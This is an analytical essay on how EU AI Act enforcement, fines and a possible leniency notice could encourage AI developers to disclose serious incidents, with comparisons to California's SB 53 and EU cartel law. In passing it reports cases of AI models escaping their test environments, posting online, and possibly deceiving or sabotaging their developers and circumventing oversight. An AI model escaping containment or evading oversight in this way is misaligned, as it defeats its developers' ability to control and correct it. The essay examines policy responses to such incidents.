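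The argument from market effects makes good sense as policy. An exemption for testing presumably assumes that tests stay contained, and whether the model was on sale makes no difference to people whose systems are attacked. The argument fits the Act's wording less well, because the exemption depends on what the provider was doing and whether it had released the model, not on where the effects occur. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it does not describe an escape well. The lifecycle argument works better for a model that the provider later releases than for one it keeps internal.

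The Commission may have a stronger argument based on the facts. OpenAI said that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to KQED. The contrast suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, an exemption for work done before release would not obviously protect tests of it. The same would be true of any Claude model that Anthropic had released before its tests went wrong.

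Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That warning seems about right, since the Commission would have very little to rely on if an incident involved only unreleased models and had no victims in the EU. The question may soon be considered more formally, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office is preparing proceedings.

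This dispute affects how much a promise of leniency would matter to developers. A developer that believes the exemption protects it expects a small fine or none, so it has little reason to accept a deal. It may also fear that filing a report would concede that the Act applies. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission would lose little by adding that a report doesn't concede jurisdiction either.

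### When the behaviour breaks no rule

OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the German wiki but stole nothing and did no demonstrable harm, according to The Next Web. KQED describes another episode from July, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the company paused the model. An authority would want to know about both episodes, because a model that escapes without causing harm may cause harm if it escapes again.

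According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

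If the behaviour clearly broke no rule, the authority would have to offer something other than leniency, such as confidentiality or technical help. But developers are seldom certain whether a rule was broken. Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is a 30% chance that what it found is a violation, with a fine of €120 million, and a 10% chance that the matter comes out if the developer stays silent. Leaving other liabilities aside, disclosure without a promise of leniency has an expected cost of €36 million, and silence an expected cost of €3.6 million. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, the authority would still have to waive more than 90% of the fine, the same share as for a definite violation, because the 30% chance reduces both expected costs by the same proportion.

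This strengthens the case for a promise that covers any violation a report reveals, with no admission required. The authority would give up fines it would seldom have collected anyway. Calling the scheme "leniency" might be a mistake, though, because a company that believes it did nothing wrong may not want to be seen applying for it.

### Credit for a report that the law requires

Where the law requires a report, a developer can be punished for silence even if the behaviour itself broke no other rule. Let G be the fine for failing to report. Reporting costs the developer only its other liabilities, L, while silence has an expected cost of p(G + L). Reporting therefore pays when

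pG > (1 − p)L.

This is the condition from the antitrust example, with G in place of F. A reporting duty can therefore give a developer the same incentive to disclose as a complete waiver, without the authority waiving anything. Like the waiver, it fails if the developer's other liabilities are too large. With a €9 million fine for not reporting and a 10% risk of discovery, reporting pays only if those liabilities are below €1 million.

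Many enforcers would see no reason to reward a disclosure that the law already requires. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took roughly this position in its Guidelines 04/2022 on fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires companies to notify the authorities of many personal data breaches, generally within 72 hours. Under the guidelines, an authority may count a voluntary report of an infringement in the company's favour if the company made it before the authority knew of the infringement, but a notification that the company had a specific duty to make is neutral. Ordinary cooperation is also neutral, since the GDPR requires that too.

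The guidelines don't govern fines under the AI Act, but their reasoning would easily apply to them. A discount for obeying the law makes the duty to report look optional. It also rewards companies that would have reported anyway, which weakens deterrence somewhat without producing more reports. But this reasoning assumes that companies will obey. If an authority is unlikely to find out about a breach, a company may well break the reporting duty too, and refusing credit gives it no incentive to report.

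A developer that discovers in September that it should have reported something in May has already committed a violation, and reporting now means admitting it. If it has no other liabilities and a 10% risk of discovery, it will come forward only if the authority waives more than 90% of the fine for lateness, as with any other violation. An authority could offer a large discount for late reports that shrinks over time, so that the fine rises the longer a developer waits. But developers might come to treat the end of the discount period as the real deadline.

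Even when a developer reports on time, the law requires it to disclose only a minimum, and an authority can reward it for disclosing more. California's minimum is low. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can comply without explaining the cause or handing over any logs, so most of what an investigator would want is voluntary.

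The EU has less room to reward disclosure because it already requires more. The Commission's reporting template of November 2025 follows the information required under the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's spokesperson has said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company plans to take. Promptness is also harder to reward in the EU. A company that reports on the second day in California is 13 days early, but under a duty to report "without undue delay", a quick report may be no more than the law requires. The Code's deadlines could still serve as a baseline.

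The data protection guidelines also leave some discretion, allowing credit when a company's cooperation reduced the harm to individuals. But a developer can't predict whether an official will judge its report unusually full, and this uncertainty lowers q, the developer's confidence that it will receive the cut.

The authority would do better to publish a list of what earns credit. The list could include information left out of the METR investigation. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure. No developer will volunteer this information without a good reason, and other developers and the authority could learn the most from it.

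### When the behaviour reveals another violation

SB 53 also allows a penalty against a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". An escape during an internal test could therefore be evidence that the developer hadn't followed its framework, even if the escape fell below the threshold for a report. The emergency office's view that the Hugging Face incident was not reportable doesn't rule out a penalty on this ground.

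Whether there was a violation may depend on the wording of the developer's own document. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity. It said that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". If a model like this later deceived its overseers and the company disclosed it, the disclosure would revive the dispute and give the company's accusers better evidence.

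A disclosure can also cast doubt on what the developer said earlier. Large frontier developers must send the emergency office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported low risk in April and a model's escape in June would probably have a good defence, as long as its staff hadn't seen warning signs before April.

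In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. Soares notes that signatories of the Code have also promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. A provider can meet these duties and still have a serious incident, because even a careful assessment can miss something. But a report of an incident gives the AI Office a reason to ask for the assessment. According to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office did something similar after the summer's incidents, when it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more.

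A reporting duty is a poor tool for extracting this kind of confession. If F is the fine for the underlying violation and the developer has no other liabilities, an honest report costs it F, while silence has an expected cost of p(F + G). Without leniency, reporting pays only if

G > F(1 − p)/p.

If the fine for the violation were €120 million and the risk of discovery 10%, the fine for concealment would have to exceed €1.08 billion to make reporting worthwhile without leniency. If the two fines were equal, the authority would have to waive more than 80% of the fine for the violation. Under the European Data Protection Board's rule, compulsory reports earn no credit. That rule would be most damaging here if an authority extended it to the violation behind the incident, because the law may require a developer to report that its model escaped but not that the company had skipped the test that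 would have caught the problem.

Leniency is most useful here, but the authority has to say precisely which violations it covers. If a developer missed the reporting deadline and also ignored its framework, a promise to overlook the late report would not protect it from the penalty for ignoring the framework, which is likely to be larger.

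## The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models

Of the three candidates, the Commission can impose by far the largest fines, so it has the most to offer a developer that discloses. Article 88 of the AI Act also gives it "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. The article's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. In practice the AI Office investigates and the Commission adopts the fine, so an AI Office official who tells a developer not to worry about a fine is only predicting what the Commission will decide.

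### Requests, evaluations and measures

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines. It will usually use these powers in roughly that order.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

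The Commission could uncover incidents it hasn't heard of by asking a broad question, such as whether any of a provider's models had left its test environment in the past year. A developer that had kept quiet about an escape would then have to reveal it or commit a second violation by answering falsely. Asking every provider of the most advanced models this question once a year would take little effort and would increase the penalties a developer risks by staying silent. The duty to report serious incidents probably gives the Commission enough reason to ask, though a provider might cite the Act's exemption for testing and refuse to answer about unreleased models.

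Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this when the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most advanced models. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to source code.

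The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules on evaluators' access to models. Evaluators may get a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change its state while they interact with it. Their access can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

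An evaluation could show that a model tends to deceive its overseers, but it's a poor way to find out whether the model did so on a particular past occasion. The AI Office has to request the developer's old logs to establish that. Evaluations are more useful for checking what a developer has already disclosed, such as whether a claimed fix works.

Article 93 covers measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

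- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Oddly, the Commission needs a prior evaluation only for the second kind of measure. It could apparently order a model off the market without one if this was "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect good evidence for such a drastic step. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission may make binding.

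Having to withdraw a model from the EU market could worry a developer more than a fine. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. Its maximum fine is €300 million, which is less than two months of its EU sales. Sales lost through withdrawal belong to L in the earlier calculation, the costs that remain even if the Commission waives the whole fine. The Commission shouldn't promise to leave a dangerous model on sale in return for a confession, so leniency can't remove this worry. The problem is smaller for behaviour found before release, when there are no sales to lose.

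### The grounds for a fine and the cap

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently

- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
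- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it has neglected a duty, not merely because its model behaved dangerously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the AI Act, thinks the Act's "relevant provisions" probably also include procedural duties, such as the general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

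The requirement of intent or negligence protects a developer that tested carefully and still did not foresee its model's dangerous behaviour, but it gives less protection to one whose engineers had seen warning signs.

The maximum fine on any of the four grounds is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A company that misleads the AI Office about an incident therefore faces the same maximum as one whose negligence led to it. The article doesn't specify whether a company that does both faces one cap or two. If there is only one, lying can't increase the fine for a developer that already expects the maximum, though fines that high will probably be rare.

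The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of that. Christoph calculated that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The maximum for an independent developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, even if its models were equally dangerous. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

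The cap on fines depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which matters for companies that grow quickly. In competition cases, the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision. If it does the same here, a developer with a turnover of €5 billion in 2026 and €15 billion in 2028 could be fined up to €150 million in 2027, but up to €450 million in 2029. Suppose fines rise in proportion to the cap, and the developer has a 10% risk of discovery and no other liabilities. The expected cost of silence is then 10% of the 2029 fine, which equals 30% of the 2027 fine. Disclosure in 2027 would therefore be cheaper than silence if leniency cut the fine by more than 70%. For a company with constant turnover, the cut would have to exceed 90%.

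Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in such a model this year therefore has little risk of a fine under Article 101 for now, and little reason to want leniency. The later deadline will matter less as developers replace those models.

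The duties have applied to newer models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. This leaves some doubt about whether it can fine providers for violations that ended during that year. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened before the power to fine took effect, so OpenAI could argue that the EU may not penalise conduct that predates the penalty. The Commission could reply that the duties were already binding, or that any failings in OpenAI's safeguards continued into August 2026. The second reply looks safer, but it depends on evidence about what OpenAI did after the incidents.

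### How a fining case proceeds

The Commission can choose whether to open a case when it learns of a violation. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 provides that it "may initiate proceedings", and it can use its other powers first. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers, and businesses that build products on a model may complain about its provider. A panel of independent scientists may also send the AI Office an alert if a majority of its members agree. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures.

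In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer's frank report might supply the evidence for both within days. This is appropriate if the danger is serious, but a cautious lawyer would warn a client who was considering disclosure.

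After opening proceedings and building a case, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission can disregard information that arrives late. Twenty-one days is a short time to explain why a model behaved as it did, although the provider will normally have known about the investigation for much longer.

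The provider can also see the file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, under strict terms. They may use the documents only in proceedings that concern the AI Act.

Under Article 9 of the Regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents to the Commission agrees that it may grant access to them under its rules on access to the file. If one developer describes how its model defeated a common type of test environment, and the Commission later relies on that report in a case against a competitor, the competitor's outside experts may read it. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but a developer can't count on that when it writes the report.

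If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if, for example, the provider gave it incomplete information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The second reason could affect even an honest developer, because a model's risks may change when users give it new tools. If the Commission does impose a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

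The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the day it ends if the conduct is continuing or repeated. An information request, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the matter spends before the Court.

A developer that stays silent should therefore consider the risk of discovery over the whole period. A risk of 2% a year adds up to almost 10% over five years and about 18% over ten. In the simplest case, where the developer has no other liabilities, the cut in the fine needed to make disclosure worthwhile falls from about 90% to about 82%. The Commission might argue that its general information requests restarted the limitation period for violations it didn't yet know about, but the Regulation refers to actions taken for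 an investigation "in respect of" the conduct, which suggests a closer connection.

It is less clear when the five-year limitation period starts for a developer that fails to report a serious incident. If the failure is a single act, the period starts when the report becomes overdue. If it is continuing conduct, the period doesn't start until the developer reports. The Commission has good reason to prefer the second reading and could state it publicly, so that developers know they can't wait out the limitation period by staying silent.

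### How real the threat is

The AI Office had difficulty obtaining information before it could compel providers to share it. In March 2026, one of its officials said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This suggests that the largest developers respond to the prospect of a penalty at least as much as to a request.

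The Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. The trade news site Forkast gives 29 August, but they must have begun earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. Mätzler's date is also preferable because Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the Office.

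Accounts also differ on who received the requests. Euractiv described two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while an unspecified number of leading developers received questions on security. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that over 30 providers received requests and doesn't separate the two groups. Euractiv's version seems more reliable because it draws on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who is the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Mätzler's account supports it, since he also reports extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

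According to Euractiv, the security questions covered protection against model theft by humans or AI, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor use after release and handle safety recommendations from outsiders. None of these questions called for a list of past escapes and deceptions, so the first round probably did little to raise the chance that a developer who had not disclosed such incidents would be found out.

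The requests also carried a rather mild threat, since a company that doesn't answer gets a second request before it risks a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv. Article 101 doesn't require a second request. Mätzler gives the requests' title as "Simple request for information", and the Commission seems to have borrowed the approach from competition law, where a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a "simple" request but not for declining to answer.

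In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these discussions aren't enough. A developer might reasonably expect its first violation to lead to meetings rather than a fine. That expectation makes disclosure less frightening, but it also makes a promise to waive the fine less likely to outweigh any lawsuits the developer fears.

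Staffing is another limit. In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission then added 38 people for enforcement, McNeil reported at the end of July (2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Forkast describes the recruitment of about 40 contract staff, with applications due by 8 September. It is unclear whether these are the same posts.

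Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 recruits joined the safety unit, it would have about half that number. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, though, and most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, so they could probably handle one or two serious cases. Routinely looking for unreported incidents would be much harder.

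The Office may learn more from insiders than from its own searches. Alongside its new powers, it launched a tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations securely, and it has promised to keep the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If five engineers know about an escape and each has an independent 5% chance of using the tool, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. Engineers on the same team are unlikely to decide independently, so the true figure could be lower or higher, but even a few reports would affect what developers expect.

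The Commission's public statements became sharper after the summer's incidents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". It had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large American companies under other laws. McNeil counted billions of euros in fines on big technology firms in the week before the new powers took effect, and added that recent antitrust fines had annoyed President Trump. Political pressure could make the Commission more cautious about AI, though it evidently hadn't stopped those fines.

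By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened a fining case under these rules. In late November it was still gathering information about incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), while an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to use the full range of its powers. According to Faisal, the proceedings the AI Office was preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December, but the decision might slip into January. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese article of 5 December, reports the same, but both articles rely on American reporting, so this may not be independent confirmation.

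Even if the cases open on time, a fine is unlikely to follow soon. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A developer deciding in December 2026 whether to disclose should treat a fine as a real possibility, though nobody can yet estimate its size from past decisions. Formal cases would make the threat more believable, but they would also mean that the first two companies to face it had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public.

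## Whether the Commission could promise a lower fine

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 provide for a lower fine when a model provider discloses a violation. The Commission could try to offer one itself, as it did for cartels in 1996. Whether it may depends on how much discretion Article 101 of the Act gives it in setting fines. It probably has enough, but no court has had to interpret the article because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under it.

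### Two lists of factors

Two articles of the Act govern how authorities set fines on companies. Article 99 mainly covers national authorities' fines on companies that supply or use AI systems, meaning the products built on models. Article 101 covers the Commission's fines on the providers of the models themselves. The seventh paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* lists ten factors, including the company's cooperation and "whether, and if so to what extent, the operator notified the infringement". Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces it, has a much shorter list.

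| Factor | Article 99(7) | Article 101(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration | Named | Named |
| Intent or negligence | Named | Required for any fine |
| Cooperation with the authority | Named | Not named |
| Whether the company disclosed the violation | Named | Not named |
| Steps to reduce the harm | Named | Only through commitments |
| Any other mitigating factor | Named | Not named |
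| Commitments under Article 93(3) or a code of practice | Not named | Named |

Article 101 also requires the Commission to respect proportionality and "appropriateness", without explaining the second term.

The difference could be deliberate, since lawyers often presume that legislators who name something in one article and leave it out of a similar one omitted it on purpose. On that reading, the Commission cannot reduce a model provider's fine because the provider disclosed the violation. Alternatively, Article 101 may list what the Commission must consider and leave it free to consider more.

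Copying the list of factors in Article 99(7) into Article 101 would not have given developers much certainty about how much disclosure would reduce a fine. Article 99 requires an authority to consider disclosure only "as appropriate", and does not set a percentage reduction. Its clause on notification also repeats one in the GDPR almost word for word, and the European Data Protection Board treats compulsory notifications as neutral under the GDPR clause.

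### The argument for discretion

The argument that the Commission could promise a lower fine has four premises:

1. The Commission does not have to fine every violation.
2. It may consider factors that Article 101 does not name.
3. It has already built a leniency programme on a similarly short list in competition law.
4. The EU courts hold it to the rules it publishes about fines.

Under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose fines, so it is clearly free not to. That alone doesn't help a developer much, because an authority that is free not to fine a company may still have no way to commit itself to that.

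It is less obvious that the Commission may consider factors other than those in Article 101. The article provides that "regard shall be had" to nature, gravity and duration, but it does not say that these are the only factors. The antitrust rule has much the same form. Gentile, Reims and Petrov explain in *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* that Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust enforcement, requires the Commission to consider gravity and duration and caps the fine at 10% of turnover. Beyond that, the Commission has wide discretion.

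The European Court of Justice has read "gravity" broadly. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), it held that gravity depends on numerous factors, with no binding or exhaustive list. Its examples, such as each company's conduct and profits, concern the offence itself, so counting a later confession as part of the offence's gravity seems somewhat strained. In the AI Act, "appropriateness" may be a better basis for taking a confession into account.

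The Commission already considers factors beyond the short list in the antitrust regulation. Under its 2006 fining guidelines, it treats cooperation outside the leniency programme as a mitigating circumstance and deducts any leniency reduction in a separate, later step (Skadden, 2015). It has begun to do something similar for AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) commit it to taking into account during enforcement that outside evaluators of models are still developing their methods, a factor not listed in Article 101 of the AI Act.

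The cartel programme is the best precedent. According to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the first company to report a cartel receives full immunity if it provides enough information to start an investigation and meets the other conditions. Companies that apply after an investigation has begun can have their fines reduced if they supply evidence of "significant added value". The first of these receives a reduction of 30% to 50%, the second 20% to 30%, and later ones up to 20%.

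The Commission had been able to fine cartels since 1962, under a regulation that required it to consider only gravity and duration. It published its first Leniency Notice 34 years later. The lack of a leniency notice for AI four months after the Commission gained its new powers is therefore weak evidence that it cannot issue one.

An AI notice could not simply copy the cartel programme's percentages. Cartel members may well face a high risk of discovery once an investigation has begun, so a modest reduction can be enough for them. A developer with a 10% risk of discovery and no other liabilities needs a reduction of over 90%, and only the immunity applicant receives that much in the cartel programme.

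### How firmly a notice would bind the Commission

*Dansk Rørindustri* concerned a cartel among makers of insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission fined the companies in October 1998, using a calculation method it had published that January, after the offences and the companies' hearing. Several had cooperated with the investigation and argued that they had done so in reliance on the Commission's earlier method. Two also wanted the terms of a draft leniency notice from December 1995, which they considered more generous than the final version of July 1996.

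The Court rejected these arguments. Companies could not rely on the Commission's past decisions, because the Commission must be free to raise fines when its policy requires, or on a draft, because it was obviously a draft. But they could rely on the final Leniency Notice, which the Commission was bound to apply. The Commission had acknowledged in the notice that it would create "legitimate expectations", the EU law term for expectations that the courts protect.

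The Court also explained that published rules bind an institution because, by announcing how it will treat future cases, it "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it then departs from those rules, a court may find that it has breached equal treatment or legitimate expectations. This reasoning should carry over to AI, since it rests on general principles of EU law and the Court developed it from an earlier case about the EU's internal rules for its staff rather than cartels.

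A developer therefore needs a final notice, adopted and published by the Commission, that states the reduction and the conditions for receiving it. A draft notice or a series of lenient decisions would not bind the Commission in the next case. The companies cited a 1987 judgment in which the Court had protected a firm that relied on two years of official tolerance for deliveries above its quota. The Court refused to extend that protection to competition policy, where the Commission needs room to adjust its fines. The Court would probably take the same view of fines under the AI Act. An informal assurance from the AI Office would be weaker still, because the Commission takes the decision.

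The Court held that even the final Leniency Notice assured companies only of a percentage reduction, not of a particular fine or method of calculation. But only the percentage matters to a developer with no other liabilities, and the method of calculation doesn't matter to one that receives complete immunity.

The conditions create more doubt. The Court allowed the Commission to refuse a reduction to a company that had supplied incomplete and partly inaccurate information, because doing so did not show genuine cooperation. Under an earlier version of the notice, a company would lose the larger reductions if it failed any of their conditions at any stage, according to the European Commission. A developer that reports a model's escape within days will often get something wrong, because it may take weeks to reconstruct what the model did. A leniency notice for AI should protect developers that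 make honest mistakes and correct them promptly.

Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, says the cartel programme offers "a high degree of legal certainty", but attributes this to past cases as well as the notice. An AI notice would begin with no past cases. The Commission could partly compensate by discussing possible applications on a "no-names" basis, as it does for cartels, though this would give frontier developers little anonymity.

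### Objections

A lawyer attacking an AI leniency notice would probably start with the contrast between the two lists. The antitrust precedent is weaker here than it first appears. Regulation 1/2003 has no companion list that names disclosure, so nobody could infer much from its failure to mention it. The AI Act has such a list, and Article 101 also names two kinds of commitment that the Commission must take into account. The legislators evidently considered what might reduce a model provider's fine and didn't include disclosure.

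The omission can reasonably be explained by who sets the fines. Article 99(7) guides authorities in 27 countries, some of which may never have fined a technology company, and a detailed list helps them act consistently. The Commission has decades of experience with fines and arguably needed less instruction. Treating the omission as a ban would also stop the Commission from lowering fines for cooperation or help for victims, which Article 101 does not name either. It would then have to fine a company that rushed to repair the damage as heavily as one that did nothing, which would be hard to call proportionate.

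The requirement that fines be "dissuasive" is a weaker objection. Article 99 also requires dissuasive penalties but allows credit for disclosure, so the two are compatible under the Act. The requirement may still limit the size of the reduction, because a full waiver would remove the deterrent, while a slightly smaller reduction would largely preserve it. In a cartel, the Commission can grant one company immunity and still fine the others, but if it waives the fine for a developer that acted alone, no one is fined.

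Article 101 requires that "fines imposed" be dissuasive. On a literal reading, a decision to impose no fine arguably complies, while a fine of 5% of the usual amount might not. A court would probably care more about the rule's purpose than its literal wording. A notice that offered a 95% reduction and explained why this still deters would be easier to defend than one that offered immunity to everybody.

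The Court of Justice can also raise a fine, and the Commission's notice would not bind it. But the Court has the same power in antitrust cases under Article 31 of Regulation 1/2003, and the cartel leniency programme has operated alongside that power. The risk arises mainly if the developer itself challenges the decision. This could matter for AI because it is disputed whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. A developer that accepted a discount and then argued in court that the Act never applied would risk losing the discount.

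None of these objections seems strong enough to defeat a carefully written notice, but they do create doubt, and by the earlier calculation even a small doubt could deter disclosure. Suppose a developer has no other liabilities and a 10% risk of discovery, and would owe the full fine if a court found the notice unlawful. A promised reduction of 95% would not make disclosure worthwhile if the developer thought there was more than about a 5% chance of losing it. Cautious developers might therefore stay silent until a court had upheld the notice, even if it was lawful and the Commission fully intended to honour it.

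### What the Commission offers now

A developer can already reduce its fine by making commitments to the Commission. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer measures to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer whose model escaped might promise to disconnect its test machines from the internet and let outsiders check the work.

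Offering commitments doesn't clearly rule out a fine for what has already happened, though it resembles a settlement. Article 101 requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine, which would serve little purpose if commitments always ended the matter. The developer also can't know before it discloses whether the Commission will accept its offer. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can reopen a closed fining case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the measures prove ineffective. The second ground could hurt an honest developer, because a fix that works on one model may fail on its successor. The Regulation introduces its list of grounds with "including", so there may be others.

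More importantly, a discount for commitments rewards developers for fixing a problem, whether or not they disclosed it. A developer exposed by a newspaper can offer the same measures as one that came forward. Let d be the discount. With no other liabilities, disclosure costs (1 − d)F and silence has an expected cost of p(1 − d)F. The discount reduces both by the same proportion, so even a generous one leaves silence cheaper unless discovery is certain.

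Much the same is true of the credit for signing the Code of Practice. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says its enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also says it "may" treat commitments implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Article 101 is slightly firmer, since under it the Commission "shall" take commitments made in a code into account. The two are consistent if the Commission must consider the commitments but need not reduce the fine.

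This credit could encourage disclosure indirectly. The Code commits signatories to reporting serious incidents, so a signatory that hides one has not implemented the Code and might lose its discount. If the discount were 20%, a signatory with no other liabilities would pay 80% of the standard fine after disclosing an incident, or the full fine if it hid the incident and the Commission found out. Disclosing would lower its expected fine only if the chance of discovery exceeded 80%.

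The guidelines are vague enough that a developer would struggle to enforce them. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them as a legally non-binding statement of the interpretation that will guide its enforcement. They may still bind the Commission, because after *Dansk Rørindustri* published rules can do so whatever the Commission calls them. But a court can only hold the Commission to what it promised, which here is that it might consider something, "depending on the specific circumstances". The legislators have also played down the Code's legal weight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to give them general validity.

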